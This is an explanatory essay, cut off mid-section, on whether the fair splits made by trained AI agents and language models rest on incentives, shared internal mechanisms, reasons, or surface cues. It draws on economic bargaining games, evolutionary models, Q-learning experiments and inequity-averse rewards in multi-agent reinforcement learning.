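# Whether trained AI agents' fairness is grounded or merely learned, and what that means for alignment

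## What fairness games measure and what "grounded" can mean

Trained AI agents often divide money and other goods fairly, even when they could keep more for themselves. Reinforcement learners, programs that improve by trial and reward, can settle on equal splits when they bargain with one another. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, often give away close to half of a sum they could keep. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) told Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to divide $100 between itself and an anonymous player. It gave away 46.4% on average, while people in the same position give about 28%.

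The model may have a general representation of fair division that shapes its choices in many settings, or it may have learned from its training text that 50 tends to follow a request to divide 100. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a generalizable pattern for social decisions and a response to cues in one particular game. Given these two possibilities, it would be rash to conclude that the model is kinder than people. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the values or principles that people intend. If an agent's fairness depends on the wording of a request, it gives little assurance about how the agent will treat the other side in an unfamiliar negotiation. Fairness here means fairness in dividing goods and dealing with other parties, not the absence of statistical bias between demographic groups.

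### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Most of the evidence comes from two games that economists first ran with human subjects. In the ultimatum game, an experimenter puts up a sum, say $10, for two people who will play once. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, compares this to a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale at any price in between creates $3,000 of value. A buyer who refuses to go above $5,300 is in effect giving the seller a choice between a tenth of that value and nothing.

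If both players care only about money, the responder should accept any positive offer, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who knows this should offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

People do not play this way. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, report that across hundreds of experiments the vast majority of offers lie between 40 and 50% of the sum, and that responders refuse offers below 20% with a probability of 0.4 to 0.6. They had earlier pooled 875 offers in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), and 71% fell in the 40 to 50% range. Large stakes do not change these results much. In one Indonesian experiment, the sum equaled three months' income for the players, and 57% of the offers were still in that range.

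Refusals vary more from place to place. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of the Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. Responders also seem to treat equal splits as special. In the classroom data behind *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (2020), responders accepted equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

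None of this shows that proposers are fair-minded. Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates from one human study of the $10 game, and multiplying each rate by the amount the proposer keeps gives the proposer's average earnings from that offer.

| Offer to responder | Acceptance rate | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
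| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A proposer who cares only about money does best by offering these responders half, so a generous offer in the ultimatum game may reflect caution rather than fairness.

In the dictator game, one player decides the split and the other cannot refuse it, so fear of refusal cannot explain what the dictator gives. In Fehr and Schmidt's survey, average giving is 10 to 25%, and the most common choices are zero and half. The best-known pooled estimate, from *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), is about 28%, and Zhang and colleagues use it as the human benchmark for their model. So fear of refusal accounts for a good part of what people offer in the ultimatum game, but not all of it.

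The cause of the rest is less clear than the word "altruism" suggests. When Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014, most of it held up. The important exception was their finding that dictators give less when the rules also allow them to take money from the other player. This is hard to explain if giving reflects a fixed concern for the other person's welfare, because a dictator who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing can still give $2 when taking is possible. Human giving evidently depends in part on what people infer about the situation from the options they have.

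### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt's 1999 paper offers the standard way of writing a taste for fairness as mathematics. They call the taste inequity aversion. For two players, player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

where x_i is the player's own money and x_j is the other's. The weight α (alpha) sets how much the player minds having less than the other, and β (beta) sets how much the player minds having more. At most one of the two penalties applies at a time, and neither applies when the players come out equal. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so that α is no smaller than β. They also keep β between 0 and 1, because someone with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away just to shrink their own lead.

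Suppose a responder is offered $2 out of $10. Accepting leaves the proposer with $8, a gap of $6, so it is worth 2 − 6α to the responder. Refusing leaves both with nothing and is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses if α is greater than 1/3. More generally, a responder accepts only shares above α/(1 + 2α). This threshold approaches one half as α grows but never reaches it, which is consistent with people almost always accepting an equal split.

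Suppose a dictator has the same $10. Each dollar given away costs the dictator a dollar but narrows the gap between the two players by two dollars, which is worth 2β. If β is greater than 1/2, the dictator gives until the split is equal, then stops because giving more would mean falling behind. If β is less than 1/2, the dictator gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data contradict this all-or-nothing prediction. In one of the experiments they cite, about 60% of dictators gave something, but less than half. To account for this, they let the discomfort of being ahead grow faster as the lead grows, rather than in proportion to it, which makes a moderate gift the best choice for some people.

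The formula still helps show what each game can reveal. Refusals in the ultimatum game are evidence about α, and gifts in the dictator game are evidence about β. Offers in the ultimatum game depend on both the proposer's β and the proposer's guess about other people's α, so even a selfish proposer can appear moderately fair. To match the human data, Fehr and Schmidt assume a population in which 30% of responders accept anything, 30% insist on at least a quarter, 30% on at least a third, and 10% on at least four ninths. A wholly selfish proposer dividing $10 with a responder from this population would earn an average of $4.50 by offering a quarter, $6 by offering a third, and about $5.56 by offering four ninths, and would therefore offer a third.

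The opposite error is also possible, because an agent can have a strong fairness disposition (a tendency to choose, demand or enforce fair divisions across a range of situations) and show no sign of it where no single player can bring about a fair result. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a market version of the game in which several proposers compete and the responder can take only the best offer. When Roth and colleagues ran it in four countries, with nine proposers to each responder, the responder ended up with everything after five or six rounds. Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts this outcome for any values of α and β. A proposer who hates inequality cannot prevent it by holding back, since somebody else will win the bid and the proposer will end up behind.

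### How training produces the behaviour

Researchers can fit an α and a β to a program's choices as easily as to a student's. The fitted values summarize those choices, but what produced the choices depends on how the program learned.

A reinforcement learner acts and receives a number called a reward. After each round or batch of rounds, an algorithm adjusts the learner's internal settings to make actions that led to more reward more likely. If the reward is the money the agent keeps, the agent will keep making fair offers only where unfair ones earn less. A designer can also build a penalty for inequality into the reward, for instance by using U_i instead of x_i as the reward.

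In pretraining, a language model is trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a vast body of text, with an algorithm correcting its settings after each error. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The pretraining text includes parents telling children to share, people splitting restaurant bills, and very probably economists describing the dictator game. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, feedback on the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning. The word "Instruct" in the Llama model's name means that it has been through post-training. Its near-equal split could come from either stage or both.

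The inference that makes the dictator game valuable with people is also weaker for language models. A human dictator keeps real money, so the selfish choice is obvious and profitable, and Fehr and Schmidt can reason that someone who passes it up has another motive. The language model in the $100 task had to reply with a whole number and received no money. Unless training has somehow made the model value imaginary dollars, it loses nothing by giving them away, and the size of the gift can't show how much it would give up for fairness. Fear of a responder's refusal is still ruled out. But the model may have given an answer that human raters would have approved of in post-training, which would explain the gift without any weighing of one player's money against the other's.

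### Three senses of "grounded"

When people ask whether an agent's fairness is grounded or merely learned, they may have any of several things in mind.

Fair behaviour is grounded in incentives if it persists because it earns the agent more, given how others can respond. The clearest case is the proposer who cares about money and offers $5 because responders usually reject $1 offers.

An agent's fairness is grounded in a mechanism if the same internal representation causes it across different tasks and wordings. This is a claim about the agent's internals, and it can hold even if the agent gains nothing from being fair.

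An agent's fairness is grounded in reasons if it follows from considerations that justify it and changes when those considerations change. Such an agent splits a reward equally between two strangers with equal claims, but unequally when one of them did all the work.

In contrast to all of these, fair behaviour is cue-bound if particular words, formats or familiar tasks trigger it and it disappears when they change. "Merely trained" is best taken to mean only this.

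The categories overlap because they answer different questions. Incentives explain why a behaviour lasts, while a mechanism explains what produces it on a given occasion and how widely it generalises. An agent that learned to make fair offers under threat of refusal might have formed a general representation of fair shares, or it might have learned only to output "5" whenever it sees a "10" in the one game it played. In the second case, incentives sustain the behaviour, but it would be useless in a different game.

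### The objection that everything in a trained system is trained

Every disposition of a trained system comes from training, so the answer to "is it just trained?" is always yes and is uninformative. People also learn fairness as they grow up, whatever evolution contributed. A chapter of *Experimenting with Social Norms* on two Fijian villages discusses how daily village life might both reflect and transmit the preferences that these games measure. *Social preferences across different populations* reviews field studies in which proposers with more exposure to markets made higher offers in both games. If being shaped in this way were enough to make fairness ungrounded, human fairness would be ungrounded too.

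The objection is right about origins, and it refutes anyone who dismisses a fairness value merely because it was trained. But it doesn't settle what the training produced. Two children can both learn multiplication at school, one by memorizing the tables up to twelve and the other by learning a procedure. Only the second can work out 17 times 23. Whether a fairness value's history could discredit it in some other way is a separate ethical question. We can test how an agent behaves outside its training conditions, and each sense of "grounded" leads to different predictions about that behavior.

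### What would count as evidence

An experimenter can test whether fair offers depend on incentives by changing what responders can do and letting the agent keep learning. If offers fall when responders lose the power to refuse and recover when they regain it, incentives were keeping them high. The agent has to keep learning because a program whose settings no longer change may repeat an old habit long after it stops being rewarded, so offers that stay fair for a short time without the veto prove little. People can anticipate a refusal, so they lower their offers as soon as the rules change, and a language model that reads the rules might do the same.

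Evidence for a mechanism has to come from more than one task. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt proposed running several different games with the same people, estimating each person's weights from one game, and checking whether they predict that person's choices in the others. A small change to the dictator game yields precise predictions of this kind. Suppose the dictator has $100 and each dollar given up becomes $4 for the recipient. The dictator then needs to give up only $20 to reach equality, which leaves both players with $80. If each dollar given up becomes 25 cents, equality requires giving up $80 and leaves both with $20. Under the formula, a dictator with a β of 0.6 gives $50 in the ordinary game, $20 in the first variant and nothing in the second, because closing the gap there costs too much. A program that has only learned to answer "50" will give $50 in all three. Zhang and colleagues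 tested their model on both variants.

However, an agent's choices alone cannot show what mechanism produces them, so a claim about mechanism also needs an intervention. Researchers can look for the internal activity that accompanies fair choices and strengthen or weaken it directly, which is called steering. If steering changes how much the agent gives in the expected direction across games with different rules and wordings, but does not change its answers to unrelated number problems, the case for a shared mechanism is fairly strong.

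Testing whether an agent responds to reasons requires a comparison in which the money stays the same and the justification changes. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, notes that people are far more likely to accept $2 out of $10 when they know that the rules prevented the proposer from offering more. The inequity aversion formula cannot produce this result, because acceptance is worth 2 − 6α in both cases, so a responder with an α above 1/3 should refuse both times. The people in the experiment were responding to what the proposer could have done, which gave them a reason for resentment only when a better offer was possible.

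An agent whose fairness rests on reasons should make the same distinction. It should also depart from equal shares when one party earned the money or needs it much more, and its split should not change when the experimenter only reorders two sentences of the instructions. Even then some doubt remains, because a language model may have learned from its training text to associate the word "earned" with larger shares. Unfamiliar considerations, or unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones, are therefore a better test than the stock examples. The test's designer also has to decide which considerations justify an unequal split, and people disagree about that.

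A cue-bound pattern should be the easiest of these to detect, by changing the game's name, total or format and checking whether the fairness disappears. But people do not pass this test cleanly either. Fehr and Schmidt mention evidence that subjects cooperate more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down, when it is called the "community game" rather than the "Wall Street Game". They suggest that the friendlier name makes players more optimistic about how fair-minded the others are. If so, the name carried information, and responding to it was reasonable. A change in behaviour after a change in wording therefore doesn't show that fairness is cue-bound if the new wording gave the agent a reason to expect different treatment from others or to owe it to them. A new name might give such a reason, though merely reordering two sentences hardly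 could.

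## Fairness learned because unfair offers are refused

An agent that cares only about its own earnings can still come to divide things equally if the other side can make an unequal division less profitable. Economists, biologists and philosophers modelled this kind of fairness, grounded in incentives, long before anyone trained a language model, mostly to explain how people acquired their norms. The agents in these models have no sympathy for each other, and many don't deliberate. Either the strategies that earn more become more common in a population, or a single learner repeats whatever has earned well before.

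### Why equal demands spread

The philosopher Brian Skyrms made a well-known argument of this kind in his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*. He used the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a resource without knowing the other's demand. Both get what they asked for if the demands fit within the resource, and otherwise both get nothing. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains the argument with a resource worth 10, of which each player can demand only 3, 5 or 7.

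Rational self-interest doesn't single out the equal split here. A player who expects the other to demand 7 does best by demanding 3, and a player who expects 3 does best by demanding 7. Both 7 against 3 and 5 against 5 are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own demand.

Now suppose a large population plays the game with randomly matched partners, and demands that earn more than the average become more common. If a third of the players start with each demand, demanding 3 always succeeds and earns 3. Demanding 5 succeeds against two thirds of partners and earns 3.33 on average, while demanding 7 succeeds against only one third and earns 2.33. Players who demand 7 become rarer, so demanding 5 succeeds more often, and eventually everybody demands half.

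From some other starting points, the players who demand 5 die out instead. The remaining mixture of 3s and 7s settles when three sevenths of the population demand 3. Everyone then earns 3 on average. A newcomer demanding 5 would earn only about 2.1, so the mixture persists, although everyone would earn 5 if they all demanded half. Demanding half is the only strategy that wastes nothing when two players both use it, since two who demand 7 get nothing and two who demand 3 leave 4 units unclaimed. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026) summarises Skyrms's simulations, in which the equal split evolved from a larger share of starting points than the unequal states did. O'Connor adds that equal division does better still when players tend to meet others who use the same strategy, as neighbours often do.

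Equal division wins in this model because it is efficient among interchangeable players. Nobody in the population needs any idea of a fair share.

### Why anyone would refuse money

The ultimatum game is a harder case, because the responder sees the offer before deciding, and refusing a dollar leaves the responder a dollar worse off than accepting it. If the strategies that earn more always spread, the population ends up offering and demanding next to nothing. Refusing is worthwhile only if it leads to some later benefit.

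Reputation is one possible explanation. Torsell describes a 2000 model by Nowak, Page and Sigmund in which proposers know responders' past behavior. Responders with a record of refusing small offers receive larger ones, so fair play can evolve.

In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues left out reputation and added mistakes. In their simulations, 100 players each have a fixed offer and a fixed minimum demand, and everyone plays everyone else. At each step, one randomly chosen player is replaced by a copy of another. Higher earners are more likely to be copied, but the modellers can weaken this tendency to represent people being bad at judging who is doing well. Occasionally, the replacement has a random new strategy instead.

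When selection was not too strong, the most common strategy was to demand a substantial share and offer more than that. For some settings, average offers were between 30 and 50% and average demands between 20 and 35%, as in human experiments.

Refusing a low offer can help a player because the proposer loses more. Suppose one player offers 0.4 of the sum and demands at least 0.4, while a stingier player offers and demands 0.2. Each proposes once. The stingier player accepts 0.4, leaving the fairer one with 0.6. The fairer player then refuses 0.2, and both get nothing from that round. By refusing, the fairer player gives up 0.2 but the rival loses 0.8, so the fairer player finishes ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. If a player offers and demands the same share, x, a higher x beats more opponents but by smaller margins. Averaged over random opponents who also offer exactly what they demand, the lead is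 2x − 3x², which is greatest when x is one third. Rand and colleagues find that this is the most common strategy when selection is very weak and new strategies are rare. When new strategies arrive often, proposers face a wide mixture of demands and do better by offering more, up to a half.

This explanation depends on relative success. The player who refuses 0.2 would have earned more by accepting it, and gains only because the rival loses more. A reinforcement learner whose reward is the money it keeps gets no benefit from a rival's loss. The result also depends on the mistakes, because offers and demands both fall back towards zero under strong selection. Rand and colleagues looked for support in an experiment with 140 people recruited online. Those who found it less clear who around them was successful did offer and demand more, but this clarity was measured with one survey question, which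 is a weak proxy for the conditions under which someone learned to bargain.

Repeated dealings between the same parties give a more direct reason to refuse unfair offers. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) bases its account of human fairness on such dealings. If two people expect to go on meeting indefinitely and care enough about later meetings, each can discipline the other by withdrawing cooperation. The folk theorem then implies that any outcome both of them prefer to having no agreement can be sustained as an equilibrium. A 50–50 division and a 90–10 division may both qualify, so the parties still have to settle on one. Binmore thinks fairness norms evolved as a way to make this choice where no dominant leader could make it for everyone. At a polite dinner party, for example, guests divide a scarce dish without discussion because they already agree roughly on what a fair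 portion is.

### Two learners who bargain repeatedly

Binmore's theory concerns norms that took many generations to form. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked what two self-interested learners would settle on if they started without norms. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of estimated values for its actions and usually takes the action with the highest value.

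The two learners play the ultimatum game over a sum of 1 and take turns as proposer. In the main version, the proposer can offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder chooses one of the same three numbers as the lowest offer it will accept. Each learner has one table for proposing and another for responding. A table has nine rows, one for every combination of offer and threshold that could have occurred in the previous round, and three columns, one for each action. The entries start at random values. In each round a learner picks a random action with a probability of 1%, and otherwise looks up the current row and takes the action with the highest entry. It then revises the entry it has just used:

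new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × (reward + γ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate λ sets how much the latest experience overwrites earlier ones. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones.

The second term in the brackets can make refusing look worthwhile. Suppose that the responder accepted an offer of 0.3 in the last round. It now raises its threshold to 0.5, the proposer offers 0.3 again, and the deal fails, so the reward is 0. Suppose also that the entry for raising the threshold stood at 3.0, and that the best entry in the next row is 5.0 because equal offers have tended to follow such refusals. With a λ of 0.1 and a γ of 0.9, the new value is 0.9 × 3.0 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 5.0), or 3.15, so the entry rises even though the round earned nothing.

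Zheng and colleagues describe the learning in two phases. During roughly the first 60,000 rounds, the learners drop combinations that produce failed deals or poor returns. They drop the threshold of 0.8 first because it seldom leads to a deal. They also drop offers of 0.8, which always succeed but leave the proposer with 0.2. An offer of 0.3 against a threshold of 0.5 earns nothing for either side, so that combination disappears too. Three combinations remain: an equal offer to a responder who demands half, a low offer to a responder who accepts it, and an equal offer to a responder who would have accepted less.

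The last of these breaks down in the next phase, because the proposer learns that it can cut its offer to 0.3 and still get a deal. The responder then sometimes raises its threshold to 0.5. If the proposer responds by offering an equal split, both sides earn steadily from it and the entries that support it grow. Otherwise, the responder goes back to accepting 0.3, and that arrangement becomes entrenched. An equal split can also break down early on, if the responder happens to try a lower threshold and the proposer lowers its offer. Once the preferences are strong, random exploration rarely changes them. Two pairs of learners with identical settings can therefore end up with different conventions.

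Which convention is more likely depends on the two learning parameters:

| Learning rate | Discount factor | What the learners do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly equal splits, with a minority of low offers that responders accept |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers that responders accept |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | An unstable mixture |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and proposers act almost at random |

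Fair play also depends on the size of the low offer. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, nearly all splits are equal when the low offer is 0.1. The share falls to around 80% when the low offer is 0.25, and at 0.45 low offers are about as common as equal ones. The size of the overgenerous offer has little effect. In a ring of 50 learners, each playing only with its two neighbours, more than 80% of play was still fair.

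Because the players alternate roles, those who always accept low offers earn 0.7 and 0.3 in turn, the same two-round total as earning 0.5 twice. Fair play can still emerge because each table includes only the rewards from its own role, as if the player would always hold that role. A further test in which the roles never changed gives better evidence that fairness can increase a player's rewards. Its results were very similar, and with fixed roles the responder does earn more from equal offers.

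Zheng and colleagues conclude that the wish to maximize accumulated reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside factors. This overstates the result, because the rules of the game also account for much of the fairness. They let the responder veto offers, make the same two parties meet repeatedly, and give the proposer unusually good information. Each row of the table records the responder's threshold as well as the offer, so a proposer who has just offered 0.5 can tell whether 0.3 would have been enough. Human proposers see only whether the responder accepted. The main version also allows no offer between the low one and a half, so we can't tell whether the learners would have settled on 0.4.

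The simulated responders also match people only loosely, rejecting offers below 20% with a probability of 80%, while Fehr and Schmidt put the human figure at 40 to 60%. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) are more cautious and accept that other models of learning may reproduce the same behaviour. They also describe a study in which learners on a grid adjust their offers and thresholds up or down instead of choosing from a fixed set. That study also found more fairness when learners valued past experience and future rewards, so that part of the result doesn't depend on having only three offers.

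### What a refusal is worth

A simplified case shows why the discount factor matters so much. Suppose one party is always the responder and faces a standing offer of 0.3. It can accept 0.3 in every round for ever, or refuse once, get nothing in that round, and receive 0.5 in every round afterwards. A reward that arrives one round later is worth γ times as much, so the two plans are worth

accepting: 0.3 / (1 − γ)

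refusing once: 0.5γ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, accepting is worth 3.0 and refusing is worth 4.5. With a discount factor of 0.2, accepting is worth 0.375 and refusing only 0.125. The break-even point is 0.6, where 0.5γ equals 0.3, so a responder more patient than that should refuse and a less patient one should accept.

The same calculation explains why fair play weakens as the low offer rises. For a low offer of l, the break-even discount factor is 2l. When the low offer is 0.1, the break-even point is only 0.2, so even a fairly impatient responder gains by holding out. When the low offer is 0.45, it is 0.9, which is also the discount factor at which the simulated learners divided about evenly between equal and low offers. The calculation is too simplified for such a close match to be expected, but it gets the direction of the effect right.

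All of this assumes that one refusal is enough to make the proposer offer an equal split. If it takes several, the responder has to wait longer for the same improvement. At a discount factor of 0.9 and a standing offer of 0.3, a responder can profitably refuse four times but not five. A proposer might try to outlast the responder. Both would be holding out for the same extra 0.2 per round, but the proposer loses more in each failed round. It gives up the 0.5 it could have kept by offering an equal split, while the responder gives up the 0.3 it could have accepted.

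The responder also needs later rounds in which to get better offers. In a round that both sides know is the last, refusing 0.3 gains nothing. Some evidence suggests that people are sensitive to this. The review by Zheng and colleagues cites an experiment on repeated trust games, in which one player hands over money that grows and the other decides how much to return. Experienced players trusted each other much less when the game had a definite end than when it could go on indefinitely.

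### When the other side has little power

If the responder loses the power to refuse, the proposer's incentive to make equal offers disappears. A proposer whose offers of 0.3 always go through keeps 0.7 in every round, which is worth 7 at a discount factor of 0.9, while equal offers are worth 5. A more patient proposer would still make the low offer, because it earns more in every round. Further learning would gradually remove any habit of equal offers from earlier training, unless a designer included concern for the other party in the reward.

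Having some power to refuse doesn't guarantee equality either. O'Connor mainly studies the Nash demand game among players who belong to visible groups. Players might wear green or yellow tags, for example, and make different demands of each color. Play within each group goes much as before, but three conventions are stable between the groups: both demand 5, greens demand 7 and yellows 3, or greens demand 3 and yellows 7.

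The unequal conventions between groups waste nothing, because 7 and 3 add up to 10, so equal demands lose the efficiency advantage they had in a single population. An individual on the losing side cannot escape by demanding more, because a yellow who demands 5 from a green who demands 7 gets nothing. The tags can be arbitrary, and the players need not be prejudiced.

How often this happens depends on the model. O'Connor describes simulations by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which players remember what earlier partners demanded and choose the best reply. Two groups most often reached the equal convention, but also regularly reached the unequal ones. In O'Connor's earlier work, unfair outcomes were highly likely under many reasonable conditions. They were impossible in a model by Popa and colleagues that let players change their tags, because anyone doing badly could join the group doing well.

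Unequal power makes unfair conventions more likely. Modellers usually represent it by changing what each side gets when bargaining fails. Suppose failure is worth 2 to a green and nothing to a yellow, and that each meets partners who are equally likely to demand 3, 5 or 7. Demanding 3 always earns either of them 3. Demanding 7 earns the yellow less than that on average, 2.33, but earns the green more, 3.67. Members of the stronger group therefore have less reason to learn low demands, and Bruner and O'Connor found in 2018 that such groups tend to end up with the larger share. In a later model by LaCroix and O'Connor, people who had learned to give way to a few powerful members of a group also gave way to the rest, who lacked that power.

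Even a group's size can affect how well its members do. Members of a small group meet outsiders more often than members of a large group do, so they learn sooner how to deal with outsiders. They often learn to make safe, low demands, which the larger group then learns to exploit. In some versions of the game, the small group has the advantage instead, because early learners do better by demanding a lot.

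Binmore's theory allows power to shape people's idea of fairness itself. In his account, a fair agreement between two people, whom he calls Adam and Eve, gives each a gain in proportion to how worthy their society considers them:

Adam's gain / Adam's worth = Eve's gain / Eve's worth

Each person's gain is measured from what they would have without the agreement. Suppose Adam and Eve are dividing 10 units, and without an agreement Adam would have 4 and Eve nothing. That leaves 6 units to gain. If their society considers Adam twice as worthy as Eve, he gains 4 and she gains 2, giving them 8 and 2 in total. Binmore compares this with the Nash bargaining solution, a prediction of what rational people would agree to if they used whatever bargaining power they had. If each values the resource in proportion to its amount, this solution splits the gain equally and leaves them with 7 and 3. Binmore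 expects perceptions of worth to drift until the fair division matches the Nash solution. Here that would help Eve a little, but Adam would still get more than twice as much as her, simply because he would have more without an agreement.

Binmore holds in *Natural Justice* that hunter-gatherers shared on fairly equal terms. In *The evolution of fairness norms*, a commentary on the book, Seabright (2006) finds it unclear on this account why the societies that came between hunter-gatherers and modern industry were so unequal. One possible answer Seabright gives is that many of them were slave economies, and slaves couldn't leave the social contract as disgruntled hunter-gatherers could.

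### Whether a taste for fairness can survive selection

Seabright's larger objection is that incentives alone could not have sustained human cooperation. Binmore assumes that people care about themselves and their kin, and cooperate with others mainly for fear of punishment. Seabright argues that if hunter-gatherers watched each other closely enough for this to work, they could have settled every division by bargaining alone, and a sense of justice would have been useless to anyone who had it. If they watched each other less closely, determined cheats would have escaped punishment. Someone who found honey in the forest, for example, could have eaten some and hidden the rest.

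Seabright finds it implausible that people observed enough to punish cheats but met too rarely to bargain over the rules, a middle position that Binmore could take. A selfish witness punishes a cheat only for fear of being punished for not doing so, so somebody has to watch the witness as well. And people need to meet only occasionally to agree on rules.

Seabright's own answer is that people evolved a real disposition towards reciprocity, returning kindness and avenging cheating even when doing so isn't in their interest. The disposition can still benefit them, because others would rather trust someone who will repay a favour regardless of self-interest, if they can recognise such a person. A few reciprocators also give selfish people a reason to behave well. He remarks that no employer would be reassured to read in a reference that a candidate's honesty depended entirely on how well he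 was monitored. The same concern could apply to a trained agent that is fair only because unfair offers get refused.

Seabright argues informally from experiments and from what foraging life was probably like. Torsell uses a formal model to test a related idea, whether a dislike of inequality can survive in competition with selfishness. Selfish players in the model value only their own share, while fair-minded players follow Fehr and Schmidt's formula, set so that they dislike being ahead as much as being behind. Players are paired at random for 50 rounds of the Nash demand game, with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. They start with random expectations, revise them in response to what the partner does, and always make the demand that seems best by their own preferences. But how fast each type spreads depends only on the resources its players collect.

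With a weight of 0.25 on inequality, the average totals over 50 rounds were as follows. Splitting equally every time would earn 250.

| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

The fair-minded type earns more against either kind of partner, so it takes over from any starting share above zero, as long as types that earn more grow faster. Torsell also simulated 1,000 populations of 200 players each, and the fair-minded type took over in 990 of them.

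Two fair-minded players do well together because they usually demand half from the start. They settle into a stable pattern after about 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 6.1 for two selfish players, so they lose fewer rounds to mismatched demands. Disliking inequality also helps them against selfish partners, because it makes them slow to accept the small share. When a mixed pair fails to reach equality, the selfish player usually gives in. The fair-minded player came out ahead in 7.2% of mixed pairings and behind in only 2.1%.

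Torsell notes that in some earlier models, a taste for fairness could evolve only if players knew their partner's type. His players don't need to know it, so at least in this game a concern for equality can spread without the recognisable signs of character that Seabright's account relies on. But the advantage nearly disappears when the unequal demands are 4 and 6, where all the totals are 222 or 223. Torsell also warns that he considered only two types and one game, and that the same preference might be a handicap in other games.

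In the dictator game, the recipient cannot refuse. A player with a weight of 0.25 would keep everything as dictator. Players with weights above one half, who also did better than selfish players in Torsell's bargaining simulations, would give away half. If everyone played both roles equally often with random partners, these generous players would receive as much on average as selfish players but keep less of their own money, so selection would work against them. A population that evolved through bargaining could therefore have a real preference for equality and share even with people who cannot refuse, but it would lose that preference if success came to depend on encounters with such people.

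## Fairness put in by design

A designer can make an agent fair without relying on bargaining or selection. The designer can add a penalty for inequality to the agent's reward, train the agent on examples or on people's reactions to its offers, or give it a fixed rule for answering unfair offers. Agents made in these ways may all divide things equally, but they behave differently when the other side is powerless or has a different idea of fairness.

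### A penalty for inequality in the reward

Fehr and Schmidt's formula describes a single choice with known payoffs. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) adapted it to reinforcement learners that play a long game and collect their rewards at different times.

The timing causes a problem. Suppose two agents each eat one apple, the second agent two steps after the first. A comparison at every step would put each agent ahead once and behind once, and would penalise both although they have eaten the same amount. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

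e_i(t) = γλ × e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

Here r_i(t) is what agent i has just received, γ is the discount factor, and λ is a further setting for how fast old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, the first agent's apple still counts for 0.81 when the second agent eats, so the gap between them at that point is only 0.19. With N agents, the reward used in training is

u_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j(t) − e_i(t), 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i(t) − e_j(t), 0)

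where both sums run over the other agents. As before, α is the weight on being behind and β the weight on being ahead. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of only 0.05. In a one-off dictator game, a β that small would have no effect. Here it can matter because the penalty applies at every step for which the lead lasts.

They tried this in two five-agent games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, waste builds up in the aquifer that waters an apple field, and no apples grow unless somebody leaves the field to clean it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can also fine another agent. The agent that imposes the fine loses 1, and the target loses 50.

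Learners that cared only about their own apples failed to cooperate in either game. Aversion to being ahead solved Cleanup. In groups of five agents with this aversion, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste and the group's total reward was high. Cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat, so an agent that is ahead quickly learns that cleaning shrinks its penalty. Aversion to being behind didn't help, because penalizing an agent for staying in the field doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

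In Harvest, aversion to being behind made the big difference. A single agent with this aversion was enough, because it fined the agents that took too much. Aversion to being ahead helped only a little. Harvest requires restraint, and whether restraint narrows an agent's lead at a given moment depends on the exact layout of the apples, which changes constantly.

Part of the benefit came from the timing of the penalty. Over-harvesting ruins the group much later, when a learner can hardly connect the ruin with its cause, but the inequality shows up at once, so penalizing it gives the learner feedback early enough to learn from. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared. The improvement in cooperation therefore doesn't simply measure how much the agents cared about equality.

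Hughes and colleagues tested fairness more directly in a smaller experiment. They put two players in separate rooms and gave one a button that sent all of its uneaten apples to the other room, much as in a dictator game. Self-interested agents never pressed it, but agents averse to being ahead did, although pressing it could only reduce the number of apples they ate. In another version, a player with fewer apples could destroy the richer player's apples, and agents averse to being behind did so even though they gained no apples.

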